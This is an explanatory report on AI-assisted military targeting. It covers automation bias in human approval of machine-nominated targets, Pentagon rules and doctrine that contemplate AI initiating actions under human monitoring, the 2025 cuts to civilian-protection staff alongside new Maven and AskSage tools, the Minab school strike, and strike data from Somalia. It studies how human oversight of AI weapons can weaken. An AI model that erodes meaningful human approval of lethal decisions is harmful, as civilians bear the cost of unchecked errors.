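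They can't have prepared all the targets that way if the system works as its founder describes. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led U.S. Central Command, said that it could "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. "Dynamically" here refers to targets that turn up during operations. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas, quotes him and adds that the growth in data created a need for more people to review and approve potential targets.

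### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In press reports from 2024, Israeli intelligence officers said that early in the war in Gaza they had taken about 20 seconds to approve each target that a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. They used that time mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules.

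Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement.

This explanation and the officers' accounts could both be true. If commanders decide in advance that a certain level of confidence is enough, the officer handling each case has little left to decide, and 20 seconds may be all the procedure requires. The commanders who set the threshold would then be at fault for the weak review, and training the officer to resist automation bias would do little good.

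Whether 20 seconds is enough also depends on how much review came before. If two analysts have spent an afternoon on the file, the last person can reasonably check the name and address and sign. If nobody else has looked at the evidence, nobody has weighed the family in the house against the value of killing the man. The officers and the Israeli military disagree about how much independent checking took place. Outsiders could settle this only with records of who opened each file, what they read and how long they spent on it.

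### What American rules require

The Pentagon says that people make every lethal decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, according to Lyngaas. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements could still be true if an officer spent only 20 seconds on each target.

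Under the main written rule, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, designs should permit "appropriate levels of human judgment." Lyngaas points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate." The phrase doesn't guarantee reviewers a set amount of time or a source of information outside the software. The directive concerns the design of weapons, so it may not apply to a program that recommends a target for an ordinary aircraft to bomb. Lyngaas also reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where in the targeting process forces may use AI.

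In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine manual, whose last public version dates from 2018. The new version is unpublished, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and The Straits Times carried its account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to the manual, a human currently initiates each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

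The same manual tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. So the new chapter is a prediction and doesn't by itself authorise anyone to remove the person who approves strikes.

Monitoring would be a much weaker safeguard than approval. An officer whose approval is necessary can stop a strike by doing nothing, but one who only monitors has to notice the problem and intervene in time. Failing to do so is an error of omission, which the West Point experiment couldn't measure.

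President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI and national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and required a review every year. No public report of an update seems to have appeared by early October, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force.

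The memorandum places responsibility for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. One such company, Anthropic, had fallen out with the Pentagon after insisting that its technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A supplier that keeps insisting on such a condition could now lose its contract. That leaves the officer's superiors as the main people who can insist that she has time to judge.

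The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day, the Army's acting secretary told the service to speed up work on systems including autonomous artillery and other fires, aiming to field them by the 2028 financial year.

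Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, reported in July that senators were taking steps to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would instead authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to test them in operational conditions, according to the National Law Review. The provision exists only in the Senate's version and may not become law. It could lead to better testing, but creating a command wouldn't determine how long a person must spend on a target. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than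 humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system that had contributed to it. That question is a better test than whether somebody approved the strike. A commander who had no time to consider it before the strike will find it hard to answer afterwards.

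### Ways to make approval mean something

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) examines accidents involving Tesla's driving software, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and recommends better training, design and procedures. A headquarters could adopt more specific remedies, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The simplest safeguard is a minimum review time. If five reviewers have a combined 2,400 minutes a day, a minimum of five minutes per target would allow 480 approvals, slightly fewer than the 500 nominations in the example. A minimum of half an hour would allow 80. The rule therefore limits the number of strikes unless the force hires more reviewers. That may be a good reason to adopt it, though a commander under attack would object. An officer can also wait out the minimum time without reading anything.

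The aircraft experiments don't show how much extra time helps. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden. The effect of having ten seconds instead of seven would also be weak evidence of the effect of having an hour instead of five minutes.

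Another remedy is to make the officer record her own assessment before she sees the program's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this in every round, so there was no group that saw the advice first, and we can't tell whether answering first helped. If it did, the cadets' 8.3 percent would be too low an estimate for headquarters where officers see the program's answer first.

In practice the officer usually sees the program's answer first, because the program has put the target on her screen. The headquarters could still hide the program's confidence score and casualty estimate until she has written down what she thinks the building is and how many people are near it. She would need evidence to work from, such as the original video. An armed force could cheaply test whether the order matters by giving officers old files with known mistakes and letting a random half of them see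 the program's assessment first.

Requiring two people to examine each of the 500 targets separately would cut the five reviewers' time for each examination from 4.8 minutes to 2.4. The second reviewer also adds little if she can see that a colleague has already approved the target, or if both read the same summary. It would probably be better to give only one target in ten a second, independent review, and to choose some of those targets at random so that apparently easy cases are included.

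The contributor to War on the Rocks proposes using AI for part of this work, as an opponent that keeps testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The AI could work as fast as the software it checks. If it had information about secret ceasefire talks, for example, it might flag that a lawful strike would end them. But officers would need time to consider its objections, and the contributor concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

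Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of ways to reduce automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations of the output that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For the depot, a button that opens last night's video may therefore help the person approving the result more than a paragraph on why the program classified the trucks as carrying shells.

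Planted errors would show whether any of this works. A small team could add false nominations to the real ones and count how many the officers reject, after making sure that no false target can reach a pilot. If the team adds ten a day and the officers reject 80 of the first 100, they probably catch between 72 and 88 percent of mistakes like these. The aircraft experiments used essentially this method, so it can measure automation bias. Planting errors might also reduce the bias, since Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check more carefully when a program's accuracy varies, but the aircraft experiments didn't test that.

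Audit records help correct the process after a mistake. When an American strike in Kabul killed the wrong people in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, as the War on the Rocks article notes. They can't do this for a nomination whose origin nobody can trace. A record that contains only the officer's name and the word "approved" wouldn't help much either. *AI, Take the Wheel* points out a similar gap in studies of judges and doctors, which show whether people followed the machine but not how long they spent on its explanation or how they reached their decision. A useful record would include the sources the officer opened, the time she spent on each, her own first assessment and the options she could see.

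Such records could also be used against her. If a superior learns from them that she clears fewer targets per hour than her colleagues, she will feel pressure to approve more. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of problem from automation bias. They write that senior officers are at fault when they make procedures that require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. She could refuse more easily if the records went to an auditor outside her chain of command and approval rates were left out of her evaluation.

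## What happened when the Pentagon cut civilian-protection staff and brought in AI

In 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the specialists who help American commanders avoid killing civilians. That year, the centre where some of them worked built AI tools for part of their job. Officials gave reasons other than AI for the cuts, and the tools do only a small part of the staff's work.

The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme is called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Hunke, who manages CIVIC's work on the United States, says its policy dates from the first Trump administration, when Congress required one. The Biden administration added an action plan in 2022 and then the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The centre cost $7 million a year, and officials put the total for such work across the commands at around $80 million, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth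 to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which carries a ProPublica investigation.

### What the specialists did

Besides studying the people and buildings around a target, the specialists sometimes acted as a red team, a group that looks for faults in its own side's plans, and argued against particular strikes. They also worked on the aftermath of attacks. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes how the centre helped Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, prepare its first interview under the programme with someone an American operation had harmed. The centre advised the command on how to question such a person and put it in touch with aid groups.

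In the year to September 2025, the centre also trained 212 people and wrote ten guides for staff officers. Much of this work consisted of persuading, questioning and teaching people. The centre's civilian employees included 12 veterans with backgrounds in targeting, intelligence, civil affairs or humanitarian work, according to the Daily Herald.

### The commanders' poll and the cuts

Soon after taking office in early 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth polled the top commanders about the programme. Officials told ProPublica that he expected the commanders to share his view that it was "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He gave them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff but keep the programme running, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme.

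Nine commanders chose the first option, a cut of nearly two thirds, because the poll offered nothing milder. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands refused all three options and asked to keep the whole programme. Megan Rose, a ProPublica reporter, told Fadel and Bowman that every commander had rejected the idea of cuts. That is a fair account of what they wanted, although nine of them did choose a cut.

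Central Command's leaders asked to keep all 16 of their specialists. They warned in a memo of an "increased risk of target misidentification" and argued that the programme made American forces more precise and therefore more lethal. But the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant in February 2025 and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that in March officials told employees of the Pentagon's policy office on civilian harm that their office and the centre would both close. The centre stayed open with a much smaller staff, and in May the department asked Congress to remove the legal duty to run it. Accounts differ on how many people left, including the one in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

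| Where | Before | After | Who gives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | More than 150 | About two dozen | Fadel and Bowman |
| Whole department | A little under 200 | Around two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| The centre | About 40 | 9 | Department of War |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | The Intercept, citing the commander |

The totals for the whole department may differ because some people counted posts and others counted the people in them. By either count, the department lost roughly 85 percent of its specialists. The Department of War describes the centre's loss as about two thirds, but a fall from 40 to nine is more than three quarters. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists to function, but it had only one when the war with Iran began.

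### The inspector general's findings

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the programme on 13 May 2026. The 2022 action plan had set 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. According to the evaluation's main text, the department had mostly met seven objectives and partly met four in February 2025, although an appendix lists six as mostly met and five as partly met. The department had fully met none of them by the deadline.

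Some of the problems began before Hegseth took office. Many offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not name an office responsible for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff disputes parts of this criticism. But the evaluators also found that work stopped or went backwards after officials proposed the cuts, even though Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026. One command had given up most of its specialists and their duties by March 2025. Another saw no point in spending money on a programme that might soon change.

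The Army also stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, which the centre needed for three of its nine legal duties. The database's first version was due in October 2025, though people who tested it had found it unusable.

The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have and follow. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* goes further and treats this as a finding of actual violation. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) adds that Hegseth is acting willfully, which the evaluation doesn't establish. The charge of violation has more support, because the evaluators also wrote that the department lacks some of the people and tools it needs to comply fully.

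Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was obeying the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The evaluators answered that the law also requires the official to oversee a working policy and the centre to perform specific tasks, and they left their recommendations open.

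None of this measures how many civilians the programme had saved. The evaluators checked whether offices had completed the planned actions, and their warnings about greater risk came from officers in the Joint Staff and the commands. In 2024 Congress's auditors recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. So when the Pentagon made the cuts, the programme had no agreed measure of success that could have shown their effects.

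### The work that software took on

The centre developed two tools during the same fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025). The first adds information about civilians to the maps that commanders use in the Maven Smart System. The Department of War calls this a "civilian environment layer" and says it supports targeting, intelligence, civil affairs and planning. One of the centre's specialists adapted it for the regional headquarters, and a targeting technician adapted it for use with NATO allies.

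The second tool is a prototype assistant built on AskSage, a general AI platform that the Army already used. The centre loaded its own guidance and reference material into AskSage so that staff could analyse data about civilians faster. AskSage and the "AI assistant" are therefore not separate replacements for staff. A company then helped the centre connect the assistant to Maven for a trial in one of the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises.

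The claimed time saving of 97 percent comes from that trial and applies to the exercise headquarters' civil affairs staff. The Intercept describes it as time saved producing civilian assessments, but the department claims it only for the narrower task of validating information about the civilian surroundings. A saving of that size would cut ten hours of work to 18 minutes, but the department doesn't say how many hours the staff saved. It also gives no error rate, so the assistant may have validated outdated records.

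| Work of the specialists | Reported role of the new tools |
|---|---|
| Describing the civilian surroundings | Maven displays the information on the commander's map |
| Validating that information | The assistant speeds it up |
| Looking up guidance | The assistant draws on the centre's reference material |
| Arguing against a strike | None |
| Interviewing survivors and judging reports of deaths | None, though a study for the centre recommends AI for analysing the data |
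| Training other staff | None |

An unnamed defence official told The Intercept that the Maven tool provided a "better layer of protection" for civilians, but the article doesn't explain what the tool was better than. A map that shows schools probably protects people better than one that doesn't. Nobody has published a test of whether the map protects them better than a specialist who phones to ask if the school has moved.

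*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains that Project Maven, the programme behind the software, set out to automate the kind of watching that civilian-protection staff do, but its aim was to find and track targets faster, not to protect civilians. An officer looking for militants and one looking for schoolchildren can notice different things in the same video.

### Whether AI was the reason for the cuts

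The public explanations for the cuts don't mention AI. The Department of War attributes the centre's losses to "resourcing priority changes". Hegseth objected to restrictive rules and to the programme's politics, and the Army considered it redundant. The DoD Inspector General describes the proposals to cut it but doesn't report that anyone expected software to take over its work.

However, the AI tools did not clearly come after the cuts. The centre was building them for its staff in the same fiscal year that most of the staff left, and the department gives no more precise date for either tool. Some of the work on the map may even have begun before the cuts were first proposed, since the centre held a session on AI at a workshop in November 2024.

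The department doesn't claim that the tools made anyone unnecessary either. It presents the time saved in the exercise as a way to free civil affairs staff for other tasks. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, which is a claim about software rather than people.

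General Erik Kurilla, who led Central Command when Hegseth polled the commanders, vouched for Maven's speed. According to Defense One, he also appealed to Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme. His support for both may be the most telling evidence, since his own headquarters evidently had work for the software and the specialists. The Pentagon's experience gives little support to the idea that software can already do the specialists' job, though it doesn't rule out that future software could.

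The danger is that officials may use a tool to justify a cut made for other reasons. An official who wants to leave the posts empty can now point to the 97 percent figure, and most of the people best placed to explain what it leaves out are gone.

### The military lawyers

In March 2026 Hegseth also ordered what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of how the armed services use their lawyers, as reported in TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*. He complained that the legal offices had grown bloated and duplicated each other's work, and that this kept judge advocates from advising commanders in the field, "where seconds and minutes count". He had already dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in 2025. His announcement, as reported, didn't mention AI.

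The review could give commanders more legal advice on targets if it moved lawyers from routine paperwork to operational headquarters. But the government was also using military lawyers for civilian work. Roughly 600 served as immigration judges and special assistant U.S. attorneys, who represent the federal government in court (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*). Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that Congress's auditors investigate this practice, and her measure had bipartisan support (Novelly, 2026, *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed*).

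The 600 military lawyers on loan left military work to fill civilian posts, and there is no sign that software prompted the move or took over their work. It is unclear how many had ever reviewed a target. Most judge advocates also handle matters such as courts martial and contracts, so the number of people checking strikes may have fallen by fewer than 600.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab. Defense One puts the toll at more than 100 children, The Intercept at more than 150 people (most of them children), and Fadel and Bowman at more than 160 people. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first counts only children and all three are minimums.

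Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, told a congressional committee in May that his staff had examined a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties and linked only Minab to an American strike. He said the investigation would end soon but was complex. At the end of August, Central Command said the investigation was still going on. More than two dozen Democratic senators have asked the Pentagon to publish it, according to Lawfare.

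Early reports on the investigation attribute the strike to outdated American intelligence. If so, the mistake resembles the missing clinic in the depot example and is the kind that civilian-protection staff exist to catch. Someone who watched the building on a school day would probably have seen children going in.

Several senators and humanitarian groups have therefore asked whether the cuts contributed. They may have, but a full staff might also have missed the school. If Central Command had kept all 16 specialists, each would have had more than 60 of the first day's 1,000 or more targets to review. They could have started weeks earlier and concentrated on doubtful cases, but a building clearly listed as military in the records might not have looked doubtful. To know whether the cuts mattered, investigators would have to establish when the school became a target, who reviewed it, and whether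 a specialist would normally have seen the file.

AI's role is even less clear. The forces used Maven in the campaign, but that doesn't show that it proposed the school as a target, ranked it or checked it against a list. Software might have repeated an error that people had made years before, held newer images that nobody looked at, or played no role at all. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing in *Questions for Congress* that Congress ask defence officials how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians from it.

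The cuts' effect on what happens after a strike is better documented. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's nine remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. In May Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, and said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Some are probably Israeli strikes and others may be mistaken, but someone has to examine them to find out. With so few people to do this, the Pentagon has also lost much of its ability to learn whether its new way of reviewing targets works.

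### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's image-recognition software reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book Shabibi draws on for his Airwars investigation. Airwars compared strikes in Somalia before and after that date.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths, at least | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Maven arrived | 64 | 25 | 0.39 |
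| After Maven arrived | 153 | 79 | 0.52 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third. Shabibi concludes only that the analysis shows no evidence that Maven reduced harm. It would be a mistake to infer that Maven increased it.

The main obstacle to judging Maven's effect is that the rules for strikes also changed. After President Trump relaxed the limits on strikes in his first term, attacks and reports of civilian casualties rose sharply in Somalia and Yemen, according to The Intercept (2025). A commander who may strike when a few civilians are probably nearby will kill more of them per strike, whatever software found the target. The Airwars figures can't separate this effect from Maven's. If the looser rules alone would have raised the rate to 0.70 civilian deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 107 civilians, and Maven might have helped reduce the toll to 79. If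 the rules alone would have raised the rate only to 0.45, the expected toll would have been about 69, and Maven might have contributed to the other ten deaths.

The numbers are also small. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase is 19 deaths, which one or two strikes on crowded places could account for. The number of strikes that used Maven's software is still secret, and the later period probably includes both strikes that used it and strikes that didn't.

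The Pentagon could make a better comparison from its own records by separating those two kinds of strike under the same rules and in the same places. Without those records, outsiders have only individual cases, such as one Shabibi describes from Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press, according to the survivor, Barakat. The attack killed his two friends and tore off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the result of a second review.

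By Barakat's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it. The vehicle might not have been attacked without the software. More accurate detection can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if the people receiving the detections lack the time or resources to find out what they mean.

### The proposal to restore 70 posts

In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the civilian-protection programme with 70 full-time staff. The plan would let every regional command have specialists again and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which works more closely with the Navy and Air Force. Defense One reports that the commanders Hegseth had polled supported it. According to Fadel and Bowman, Hegseth had not approved it by the end of August.

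Seventy posts would be about 35 percent of the original staff, which is what would have remained under the mildest option in the 2025 poll. The Pentagon may therefore end up with the staffing level that nine commanders reluctantly accepted, after more than a year with almost no staff. Congress may also require the Pentagon to have an office for reducing civilian harm. Lawfare notes that a recent bill on military AI would do so.

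The return of 70 people wouldn't by itself restore the review of targets. The duties Colby listed for them were investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people whom American forces had harmed, all of which come after a strike. The specialists would also need somebody to listen to them. During the 2025 air campaign in Yemen, which killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count and at least 224 by Airwars's, the centre tried to examine the strikes but was "boxed out", a defence official told The Intercept. An official quoted in the same article thought Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.
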